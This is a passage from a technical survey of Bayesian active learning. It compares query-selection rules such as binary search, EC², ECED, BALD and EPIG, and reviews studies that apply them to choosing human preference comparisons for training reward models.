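Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, study how much a learner can lose this way. The learner must identify the true hypothesis among $n$ by running tests, such as labels, medical examinations or experiments, each with a cost. In the simplest version, the tests have no noise, so their outcomes eliminate hypotheses as in query by committee, and the learner stops when only one remains.

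*Generalised binary search* chooses the test that should eliminate the most probability per unit of cost. If hypotheses with a share $F_x$ of the remaining probability predict outcome $x$, the expected share eliminated is

$$1-\sum_x F_x^2.$$

This is also the chance that two randomly drawn hypotheses predict different outcomes, which is how often the two-member filter would accept the test. When all tests have two outcomes and equal costs, binary search and expected information gain rank them in the same order, because both rank more even splits higher. With three outcomes the orders can differ. Binary search ranks the earlier noiseless split of four, four and zero above the split of six, one and one, while information gain ranks them the other way round.

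Finding the cheapest sequence of tests is NP-hard, and so is getting within a factor of the optimum that grows more slowly than $\log n$. Binary search comes close to that limit. If $p_{\min}$ is the starting probability of the least probable hypothesis, Golovin and colleagues give the bound

$$\text{cost of binary search} \le \big(\ln(1/p_{\min})+1\big) \times \text{lowest possible cost}.$$

For 1,000 equally probable hypotheses, the factor is 7.9. The bound relies on *adaptive submodularity*, a form of diminishing returns. Here it means that running a test later never increases how much of the original probability it is expected to eliminate. A learner that looks only one test ahead therefore can't miss a combination of tests that is worth much more than the individual tests.

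### When only the class matters

A doctor can sometimes choose the right treatment without knowing which condition a patient has. Suppose a patient has one of 100 equally likely conditions, each with its own test. Ninety-nine are treated with the same drug and one with surgery. The doctor needs to run only the test for the condition treated with surgery.

Golovin and colleagues describe this example for any number $n$ of hypotheses. Every test is expected to eliminate the same amount of probability, so binary search may leave the surgical test until last. It then needs about $n/2$ tests on average, or 50 for this patient. Breaking ties at random would reduce the average to about 34. The problem would remain without ties, because binary search and BALD would both rank the surgical test last if the surgical condition were slightly less probable than the others.

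The obvious remedy is to measure information about the *class* (here, drug or surgery) instead of the hypothesis. The surgical test then gives 0.081 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the class, and every other test gives 0.00015 bits.

That remedy can fail badly too. Suppose the learner must find a number from 1 to 1,024, and someone has flipped a coin and hidden it. The learner can look at the coin, ask whether a particular binary digit of the number matches the coin (1 for heads, 0 for tails), or guess the number. Each number is a class of two hypotheses, one for each side of the coin. Looking at the coin and then asking about each of the ten digits always finds the number in 11 tests.

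A learner that maximizes information about the number would never start this way. The coin alone gives no information about the number, and neither does a question about a digit while the coin is hidden. A guess gives 0.011 bits, so the learner guesses one number after another and needs about 512 guesses on average. Golovin and colleagues prove that in this family of problems, with $n$ hypotheses, the learner needs on average at least $n/(4\log_2 n)$ times as many tests as the best strategy. For these 2,048 hypotheses, that is about 47 times as many. The result covers every rule that looks one test ahead and uses only the class probabilities, including the rule that maximizes the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the final decision.

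BALD also finds the number in 11 tests, because the coin and the digit questions each give 1 bit about the combination of number and coin. In the patient example, BALD fails, but choosing tests by their information about the class works.

### Cutting edges between classes

Golovin and colleagues propose an algorithm, EC², that handles both problems. It draws an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes, with a weight equal to the product of their probabilities. A test outcome cuts an edge if it eliminates the hypothesis at either end. The learner chooses the test expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost, and stops when no edges remain.

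| Test | Information about the hypothesis (bits) | Information about the class (bits) | Expected share of edge weight cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: surgical test | 0.081 | 0.081 | 100% |
| Patient: any other test | 0.081 | 0.00015 | 2% |
| Number: look at the coin | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Number: ask about a digit | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Number: guess | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.3% |

Looking at the coin leaves one hypothesis for each number instead of two. This reduces the edges between each pair of numbers from four to one, which counts as progress even though all the numbers are still equally probable.

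The weight of the edges cut has the same diminishing returns as the probability eliminated in binary search. EC² therefore needs at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times as many tests as the best possible strategy, or about 16 times as many with 2,048 equally probable hypotheses. In the number problem, it uses 11 tests.

To deal with noise, Golovin and colleagues turn each combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of errors into a separate noiseless hypothesis. For example, if exactly one of $N$ tests will give the wrong outcome, each original hypothesis becomes $N$ copies, one for each test that could be wrong. Each hypothesis's copies form a class, because nobody needs to know which test failed. If running every test would still leave some doubt, the classes instead group the sets of outcomes that lead to the same decision.

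The guarantee weakens quickly when errors are independent. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no tests of equal cost, each wrong 10% of the time. The least probable combination has a probability below $10^{-20}$, so the bound is more than 93 times the optimal cost, even though running all 20 tests costs at most 20 times the optimum.

EC² is also slow because there are so many error patterns. A faster approximation scores a test by the expected fall in $1-\sum_h P(h)^2$, the Gini impurity of the posterior. Volume removal, the rule that could favor a question that offers two identical options, uses the Gini impurity of the predicted answer. The approximation avoids this problem because a test whose answer leaves the posterior unchanged scores zero.

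### Theories of economic choice

Golovin and colleagues tried the approximation on four theories of how people choose between gambles. One was that people maximize expected value. Another was prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities. The third was based on the mean, spread and skewness of the payoffs, and the fourth on constant relative risk aversion. Each test was a choice between two lotteries with possible payoffs of −$10, $0 and $10.

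In 1,000 simulations with noisy answers and one fixed version of each theory, the new score identified the right theory significantly more accurately than information gain, which beat random choice. Consensus entropy, binary search and value of information all did worse than random choice. When the theories had several possible parameter settings, information gain did marginally better than the new score.

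These simulations provide little evidence that grouping hypotheses helps. With fixed parameters, each theory was a single hypothesis, so there was nothing to group. With varying parameters, the learner could have ignored differences within a theory, but the advantage disappeared. The researchers suggest that some settings may have been too hard to distinguish, and note that the wider range broke some of the score's assumptions. They also used the score to question 11 people, who each made 30 choices. Expected value best described seven of them, prospect theory two, and the other theories one each.

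Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, provide a better test of grouping. They simulated choices between lotteries under six theories, each with different parameter settings, and had about 16,000 pairs of lotteries to choose from. One rule chose pairs to reduce the entropy over parameter settings, which is BALD's objective. It did much worse than their method, which chose pairs only to identify the theory.

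Chen and colleagues' method, ECED, adapts EC² to noisy tests. The simplest adaptation would multiply each hypothesis's probability by the outcome's probability under that hypothesis, and score each test by the expected fall in edge weight. They show that this can score a useless test above an informative one. Suppose hypotheses 1 and 2, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, belong to one class, and hypothesis 3, with a probability of 0.4, belongs to another. The edges have a total weight of 0.24. A test that is a coin flip halves every probability, so each edge keeps a quarter of its weight and the test scores 0.18. A noiseless test that separates hypothesis 1 from the other two scores only 0.112.

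ECED instead discounts a hypothesis by the ratio

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{probability it gave to the observed outcome}}{\text{probability it gave to its most likely outcome}},$$

and subtracts a correction so that uninformative tests score zero. In the example, the coin flip now scores 0 and the noiseless test still scores 0.112. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for yes-or-no tests whose error rate is the same under every hypothesis. Compared with the best policy that achieves a somewhat lower error, ECED needs more tests by logarithmic factors and by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the highest error rate. This last factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

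They also cite a result that favours BALD. If the outcomes of different tests are independent once the target is known, greedily maximizing information about that target comes close to the best possible policy. BALD's usual assumptions meet this condition when the target is the hypothesis itself. The condition often fails when the target is a class of hypotheses, as in the number problem, where the coin and the digit questions remain linked even when the number is known.

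### Classes of neural networks

Each neural network is a hypothesis, and most differ slightly from one another, so there may be no obvious equivalence classes. In *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021) ignore the difference between two networks unless their predicted labels conflict on more than a threshold share of a set of unlabelled inputs. The threshold is a fraction of the current error rate, so the learner starts by separating very different networks and moves on to finer differences as it improves.

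For each pair of networks above the threshold, the score uses ECED's ratios to measure how much a label should discount the pair. On a version of the MNIST digits with repeated images, the method beat every other method tested, including BatchBALD, and on a balanced set of letters and digits it was slightly better than BatchBALD. However, the score leaves out ECED's correction for uninformative tests. If two very different networks both give "yes" a probability of 0.65 on some input, the pair adds 0.25 to the input's score, even though the label cannot help separate them. Two networks that are certain of opposite labels add 1.

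### Information about future labels

Another way to ignore unimportant differences is to use EPIG, the score that did better than BALD in Hu and Mussmann's comparison. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, introduced it as the *expected predictive information gain*. The designer supplies a distribution $p_*$ of the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. If $x_*$ is an input drawn from it and $y_*$ is its unknown label,

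$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_*}\big[\,I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\,\big],$$

where $I$ is mutual information. A committee provides everything needed to estimate it. The learner first calculates the committee's joint probability for each pair of labels,

$$\bar P(y, y_*) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} P_m(y \mid x)\,P_m(y_* \mid x_*),$$

then takes the KL divergence from this distribution to $\bar P(y)\,\bar P(y_*)$, and averages the result over a sample of future inputs. If the hypotheses predict the same label probabilities for every future input, EPIG is zero. It can never exceed BALD, because a label can only inform the learner about future labels through the hypothesis.

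In the coin game, the picture of a coin halfway along the level has an EPIG of 0.32 bits if every future picture will show a displaced coin, 0.032 bits if one in ten will, and zero if none will.

EPIG can also reverse BALD's order. The table compares the clear split, A, with the single dissenter, D, for three kinds of future input.

| Labelled input | BALD | EPIG, future inputs like A | EPIG, future inputs like B | EPIG, future inputs like D |
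|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clear split) | 0.714 | 0.547 | 0 | 0.162 |
| D (one dissenter) | 0.562 | 0.162 | 0 | 0.413 |

BALD always selects A. If the future inputs are a mixture of A and D, EPIG selects D once D makes up more than about 60% of them. No label helps if all future inputs are like B, because their labels are pure noise.

EPIG also avoids the problem in Freund and colleagues' pair of high-low games, where a learner could get 1 bit from every label in one game and never learn about the other. As the first game's interval shrinks, fewer future inputs fall inside it, so the EPIG of its midpoint falls and the second game becomes more valuable than the first.

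### How BALD fails on large pools

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the gap between BALD and EPIG can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a Gaussian process models a function whose values at distant inputs are almost independent, and the designer cares only about inputs between 0 and 1. The learner requests labels at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, the information these labels give about the function grows without limit, while the information they give about its values between 0 and 1 falls to zero. When $M$ is 10, the ten labels give about 5 bits of information about the function, but practically none about its values between 0 and 1.

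A simulation shows the same problem with a realistic choice of inputs. The task was to classify points in two dimensions, most of them near the centre and a few far out. The learner started with two labelled points from each class and requested labels until it had 50. Over 100 runs with a pool of 100,000 points, BALD did far worse than random choice because it kept selecting extreme points. EPIG did well. Larger pools contain more extreme points, so BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, even though every pool came from the same distribution as the test points.

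In one test, the task was to tell images of 1s from images of 7s. The pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, so four fifths of it was irrelevant, and people labelled those images "neither". EPIG beat BALD by a very large margin in this test. The margin was smaller but still clear when all ten digits mattered, whether the pool was balanced or had ten times as many images of the digits 5 to 9 as of the rest. On three other datasets, EPIG did better than BALD or about as well.

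In the digit tests, EPIG kept its advantage when the researchers drew the future inputs from the pool, without any knowledge of the real target. A designer can therefore use it without a separate sample of future inputs. For classification, though, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because it compares each candidate with many future inputs. It still takes much less than Roy and McCallum's direct estimate of future errors, which requires updating the model for every possible label of every candidate.

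### Some errors matter more than others

EPIG treats all prediction errors according to the logarithmic loss, but a hospital may care far more about missing an urgent scan than about a false alarm. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) shows how any loss leads to its own selection score. Suppose $z$ is what the designer wants to know, $a$ is an action, and $\ell(z,a)$ is the loss from taking it. The uncertainty that matters is the lowest expected loss any action can achieve under the current beliefs,

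$$h_\ell[p] = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}\big[\ell(z,a)\big],$$

and the learner chooses the input whose label should reduce it most. With the logarithmic loss, this uncertainty is entropy. The score is then BALD if $z$ is the hypothesis, and EPIG if $z$ is the label of a future input. To favour the urgent scans, the designer can multiply the loss by a weight, and the framework gives a weighted version of EPIG. The minimum has a simple formula for a broad family of losses that includes weighted logarithmic and squared losses.

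Choosing inputs with a score based on the wrong loss can be worse than choosing them at random. In one experiment, a learner estimating a curve started with three labelled inputs and chose 25 more to label. One score used ordinary squared error, and another used squared error weighted by $e^z$, which makes errors on high values count more. The table gives the average loss over 25 runs.

| Way of choosing inputs | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
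|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Score for squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| Score for weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each score did best on its own loss. The weighted score gave a higher squared error than random choice, because the learner neglected the low parts of the curve.

Targeting a decision directly can also make the learner short-sighted. Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 0.9, its rival has 0.1, and each answer is right 80% of the time. The designer only has to pick the more probable hypothesis. One contrary answer lowers the favourite's probability to 0.69, which doesn't change the choice, so a single answer has zero value. But two contrary answers lower it to 0.36, and getting two answers cuts the chance of a wrong choice from 10% to 7.2%. BALD gives the first answer a score of 0.10 bits. The argument for hard votes has the same weakness, because it treats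 a label as worthwhile only if it could change a classification.

### One label or several

Paplhám and colleagues distinguish between two goals of active learning, gaining information about the hypothesis and achieving low error after retraining. For the first goal, BALD by definition chooses the best single input to label. For the second, the best single input is the one with the largest *expected error reduction*, which Roy and McCallum estimate. Neither rule is guaranteed to be optimal when the learner requests labels over several rounds.

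BALD can fall short even on its own goal. Suppose, for example, that hypothesis 1 has probability 1/2, hypotheses 2, 3 and 4 have probability 1/6 each, and all four predict labels with certainty.

| Input | Hypotheses that predict "yes" | BALD |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 2 and 3 | 0.918 |
| Z | 2 and 4 | 0.918 |

With a budget of two labels, BALD starts with X. Whichever input it picks next, two hypotheses remain with probability one third, and the two labels give 1.46 bits on average. Labeling Y and Z instead always identifies the true hypothesis and gives 1.79 bits. The methods based on future predictions and losses usually look only one step ahead too, so nothing guarantees that they avoid this problem.

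Paplhám and colleagues also tested whether a perfect measure of the current model's error on an input would be a good selection score. It might not be, because a model can be badly wrong about an image whose label doesn't help it predict any others. They had images with several labels each, so they could calculate the model's *regret*, the excess loss that BALD estimates when the loss is logarithmic. On a suite of image datasets, choosing the images with the highest true regret did about as well as random choice or worse. On a dataset of faces with apparent ages, it reduced the error by 2.8% or 7.5% compared with random choice, depending on the training method. In both cases, choosing images by standard scores, such as the entropy of the network's prediction, generally worked better.

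### The case for identifying the hypothesis

BALD's supporters can reply that the designer often doesn't know which inputs and losses will matter. A learner that has identified the true hypothesis can make the best available prediction for any input and choose the best action under any loss. A learner that used EPIG may have to start again when its purpose changes. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians often value a model's parameters in their own right, which makes information about them a natural goal.

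The coin game shows why this reply matters. If a designer expects 1% of future levels to have a displaced coin, the picture of one would have an EPIG of 0.0032 bits, and the learner would request its label only after anything more useful for ordinary levels. If the agent later plays mostly levels with displaced coins, the missing label matters most. Goal misgeneralization arises from this kind of change, so a score based on the designer's forecast of future inputs may miss it.

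The reply is strongest when there are few hypotheses and each has a clear meaning, since the learner can then realistically identify the true one. It is weaker for a large neural network, which has far too many distinguishable versions for any labelling budget to tell apart. The learner will run out of labels with most questions about these versions unanswered, and BALD does not prioritise the useful ones.

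The designer can also protect against a wrong forecast without returning to BALD, by adding rare but important situations to the sample of future inputs. If displaced coins make up a fifth of that sample, the picture's EPIG rises to 0.064 bits, 20 times its value under the 1% forecast. But the designer has to think of the situation in advance, whereas BALD needs only an input in the pool on which the hypotheses disagree.

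## Tests in learning from human preferences

Choosing which inputs to label is especially valuable when each label is a person's judgement of which of two behaviours is better, because these judgements take time. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take about four years of full-time work. Each hypothesis here is a *reward model*, a function that gives every behaviour a score. Developers fit reward models to people's comparisons and then train a robot or chatbot to score highly.

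### Reward models as hypotheses

Most of this work uses the *Bradley-Terry model*. If a hypothesis gives behaviours $a$ and $b$ the rewards $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the probability that the person prefers $a$ is

$$p(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

This is the two-option case of the choice rule that Bıyık and colleagues used for their robots. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward can be learned from comparisons. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

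The model also makes label noise vary between pairs, which is when the selection scores diverge. Suppose half of a committee predicts a reward difference of 3 for one pair and the other half predicts −3. For another pair, the two halves predict 0.1 and −0.1. Like inputs A and C, the two pairs have the same vote entropy and the same consensus entropy, but BALD is 0.72 bits for the first and 0.002 bits for the second.

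*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from simulated robots and Atari games, and usually chose between them within five seconds. The researchers trained several reward models on random resamples of the answers and requested labels for the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. The most informative possible pair then matches input A exactly and yields 0.714 bits.

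Christiano and colleagues called the variance score "a crude approximation" and found that it impaired performance on some tasks. They wrote that the learner would ideally choose queries by their expected value of information. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) later summarized these results as showing that the method reduced the number of labels needed in around three quarters of the tasks.

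### A null result for language reward models

Gleave and Irving tried the same idea on summaries of Reddit posts, using comparisons that people had already made. Each committee member started as a copy of one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new, random final layer and trained the whole network on its own random half of the labels. At each step, they drew 16 pairs at random and added the label of the highest-scoring pair, up to a total of 4,096 labels.

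None of the three selection methods tested did significantly better than choosing pairs at random. The first scores each pair by the variance of the committee members' probabilities. The second uses the uncertainty of the overall prediction, which for two labels ranks pairs in the same order as consensus entropy. The third, Thompson sampling, picks a committee member at random and chooses the pair to which that member gives the highest reward.

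The overall uncertainty score failed because people often disagree about which summary is better, and the amount of disagreement varies greatly between pairs. Variance should have avoided that problem. To find out why it didn't, the researchers trained a model on all the human labels and used its predictions as the true label probabilities for a new committee. This let them compare the committee's variance on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

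Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. The five networks that all learned "go right" would then be an example of the same weakness. If Gleave and Irving are correct, BALD would probably have failed too, since it uses the same predictions. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how to build a committee than about which score to compute from it.

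### Twelve control tasks, sixty queries

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, September 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the rules. It used 12 tasks in which a simulated body runs or hops, a hand twirls a pen, or an agent finds its way through a maze. For each task, the learner started with eight labelled pairs of movements and requested labels for 60 more from a pool of 150,000. Its reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

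A program supplied the labels by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the task's true rewards. It labelled the worse movement as better in roughly 5 to 15% of comparisons, depending on the task. The researchers measured the log-likelihood of 3,000 other comparisons under the learned model and repeated each test with 12 random seeds.

The experiments compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward model. Four were an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation, and sampling only the last layer's weights. The fifth, the paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, describes the network with 200 numbers instead of thousands of weights. It keeps a normal distribution over those numbers and updates it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Every method except the ensemble used 100 sampled networks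 as its committee.

The learner chose queries by information gain, disagreement or consensus entropy. The formula for information gain is the average KL to the consensus, so the test covers that score as well as BALD. Disagreement is the variance of the members' predicted labels. If a share $F$ of the members vote for the first movement, this variance is $F(1-F)$, which ranks pairs in the same order as vote entropy. With five members, the variance can take only three values, so many of the 150,000 pairs must tie.

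Information gain did best overall, followed by disagreement and then consensus entropy. This is the expected order when label noise varies between pairs. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling were the two strongest methods, but neither did better than its own random version when used with disagreement or consensus entropy.

Zhou and Bıyık write that information gain was the only score with which all five methods did at least as well as with random queries. The results of their significance tests, which compare the average height of the learning curve with and without active selection, are more mixed.

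| Representation of uncertainty | Gain from choosing queries by information gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The gains are clear for the first three methods. Dropout gained nothing, and the researchers conclude that PreferenceEKF performed on par with its random version. They report no such test between the three scores, so the ranking of the scores is based only on the curves. Two of the 12 tasks also strongly influenced that ranking. PreferenceEKF did very badly with disagreement on one pen task and one maze, which accounts for its poor average with that score.

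How a method represented uncertainty mattered more than how it chose queries. When every method chose queries by information gain, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, 0.21 higher than the Laplace approximation and 0.25 higher than dropout. Active selection added only 0.01 to its score, so PreferenceEKF with random queries would still score about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with active selection. PreferenceEKF was also the best method when every committee had five members, so its larger committee doesn't explain the advantage.

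### Language models without a committee

Several studies from 2026 test active selection on language models, but most of them use other kinds of uncertainty. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The model generated new responses throughout training, and another AI model labelled the pairs.

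Their selection rule has two stages. It first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, which DPO calculates from how far training has changed each response's probability. The rule uses no committee, so it cannot measure disagreement between hypotheses. Its second stage favours pairs whose label the model can already predict, which is the opposite of choosing by consensus entropy.

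Oh and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's response to the response from the same model before DPO. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over choosing pairs at random, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. With one strong reward model as the judge, models trained with either method won about 50–60% of comparisons.

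Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, with a safety model as the judge, random selection reduced its accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points between runs. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The effect was much smaller for the two other models tested on this task.

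Xu, Parmar and colleagues did find large gains on mathematics and physics problems in *COACT* (2026). Their method samples eight answers to each problem and measures what share agree. It sends the problems with the least agreement to GPT-5, which is given the correct answer and labels a pair of responses. It also sends some problems whose answers agree but that look unlike those the model has solved before, since the model may be consistently wrong about them.

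The variation ratio is one minus the share of the most common answer, but here the votes are repeated answers from one model. They can differ because the model answers at random, even when hypotheses about what people want don't disagree. The method also trains on the model's own labels when its answers agree, and on new problems that it writes. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama3-8B solved after four rounds of 300 labels.

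| Way of choosing what to label | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Highest entropy | 36.6 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| Least certain preference | 37.3 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| Entropy and preference certainty combined | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| CoAct, selection only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| CoAct, complete method | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

Without the extra training data that the model labelled or generated itself, CoAct's selection did worse than the combined rule on all three sets of problems, and no better than random choice on MATH. Most of CoAct's advantage therefore came from that data.

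Selection also mattered less for a stronger model. With Qwen3-4B, which solved 88% of the GSM8K problems before training, the best and worst methods finished within 1.3 points of each other. On MATH, random choice did slightly better than all three rules based on entropy or preference certainty.

The two studies also define selection by preference certainty differently. Both credit the idea to a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues, but Oh and colleagues choose the pairs with the largest difference in reward, while Xu and colleagues describe choosing the pairs with the least certain preference.

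### Rules based on confidence intervals

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the rules compared here because it uses an ensemble. For each prompt, 30 language models each write a response, and several small networks on top of a fixed language model predict the reward of each response. The mean and standard deviation of these predictions give a confidence interval for each reward. The learner picks two responses, a large language model judges which is better, and the ensemble trains on the result.

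One of their selection rules, *InfoMax*, picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest confidence interval. This measures how far the members' predictions spread, but it isn't BALD. The rule treats the uncertainties in the two rewards as independent, although the label depends only on the difference between the rewards.

Suppose five members give one response rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each gives the other response exactly 1 less. Every member then predicts the same preference with probability 0.73, so BALD is zero. If the reward intervals extend one standard deviation either way, the probability ranges from 0.14 to 0.98, so InfoMax gives the pair a high score.

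Two new rules, *DRTS* and *DeltaUCB*, select pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. DRTS draws random rewards from the learner's current beliefs and pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference that the confidence intervals allow. The researchers used each rule to build a dataset, then trained a new reward model and a new chatbot on it. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

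| Way of choosing pairs | Chatbot, average of four benchmarks | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against small model, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random choice for training the chatbot and about equal to it for training the reward model. 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better chatbot than 60,000 chosen at random.

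The rule in the last row always compares a response from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and assumes that the large model's is better. Nobody judges any pair, so the learner gets no new information about what people prefer, yet this rule produced the best chatbot. A good training example for DPO clearly shows a better and a worse response, and its label may be easy to predict. The rule's advantage also depended on DPO. With two other training methods, it did much worse, and random choice became more competitive.

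Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, take into account where a confidence interval lies as well as how wide it is. Their aim is to predict which response wins in every pair, so a pair needs no more labels once the interval for its reward difference excludes zero. Their score for a pair is

$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated reward difference}|.$$

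Suppose the estimated difference is 4 for one pair, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 0.1 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the half-width is two standard deviations, the first pair's interval runs from 1 to 7 and its score is −1. The second pair's interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6 and its score is 0.4, so the learner requests the second pair's label. If the uncertainty is normal, BALD would choose the first pair, whose label has an expected information gain of about 0.05 bits, against 0.01 for the second. The score is based on the same argument as hard votes, that a label is worth obtaining only if it could change the predicted winner.

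Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save in an idealised case with $d$ unrelated questions, where one has a small reward difference $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. A rule based only on the width keeps selecting all the questions until the hard one is settled, which takes a number of labels proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$. Their rule stops selecting the easy ones and needs a number proportional to $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$, again ignoring logarithms. For ten questions and a difference of 0.1, these expressions are 1,000 and 110.

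They tested the score on people's recorded judgements of helpful and harmless responses. They kept a language model fixed, trained only a linear reward function on its features, and requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the reward function predicted held-out judgements more accurately with their score than with five other selection rules, including random choice. With their score, the reward function also picked better responses from sets of eight, as measured by two other reward models, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

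One of the five rules, *D-optimal design*, is close to BALD. It chooses the pair that most reduces the volume of the region of plausible parameters. For a linear reward function with a normal posterior, it ranks pairs almost the same way as BALD when a single label can change the posterior only a little. D-optimal design did well early on and then stopped improving. Zhao and Jun explain that it doesn't use the labels it collects, but their printed formula depends on the current reward estimate, which leaves some doubt about how closely the version they ran resembles BALD.

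### Pools, labellers and measures

These studies reach different conclusions partly because their pools offer different choices. Gleave and Irving's learner could choose only among 16 random pairs at a time, and they note that writing new pairs of summaries might have produced more informative comparisons. Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-trained model's responses already make good training examples, which leaves little to gain from choosing among them. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the 30 models differed greatly in ability, so a rule could pick pairs with a much larger quality gap than random choice would.

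Simulated labels also favour active learning. In the control tasks, they came from one reward function and followed the same Bradley-Terry model that the learner assumed. When Zhou and Bıyık replaced them with answers from many people, all five methods predicted preferences poorly and none gained from choosing its queries. They suspect that the people wanted different things, which one reward function cannot represent. Zhao and Jun did find a benefit from active learning with recorded human judgements, but their linear reward function had far fewer uncertain parameters than a whole network.

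The measure of success can reverse a ranking, as with InfoMax, or hide a difference. Zhou and Bıyık used the learned reward models to train agents on existing recordings of behaviour. The agents performed about equally well, although the reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences. Part of the reason may be that rewards can have little effect on this kind of training when the recordings already show expert behaviour.

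The computing time needed to choose pairs also varies. A whole PreferenceEKF run took 12.1 minutes with active selection and 9.9 minutes without it. The extra 2.2 minutes matter little if a person has to supply the labels, but a twentyfold increase in training time is hard to justify when an AI judge can label more pairs cheaply.

### Predicting preferences and identifying the goal

These studies report how well a reward model predicts other comparisons or how well a trained agent or chatbot performs. None of them directly measures whether the learner has identified the intended hypothesis. The earlier robot experiments by Bıyık and colleagues came closer, because they compared the learned weights with the true ones.

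Zhao and Jun also ran a simulation with a known reward function and counted the pairs whose winner the learner could predict with confidence. But two reward functions can rank every pair in a pool the same way and still reward different behaviour elsewhere, as "get the coin" and "go right" do when the pool contains only ordinary levels.

A direct test would give the learner two or more candidate goals that mostly agree and count the labels it needs to find the right one. Suppose two goals predict different answers for only one pair in 1,000. Sixty random labels would include such a pair only 6% of the time, but BALD would select one first if the learner's committee included both goals. A test set of 3,000 comparisons would contain about three of these pairs, so learning the wrong goal would lower test accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.
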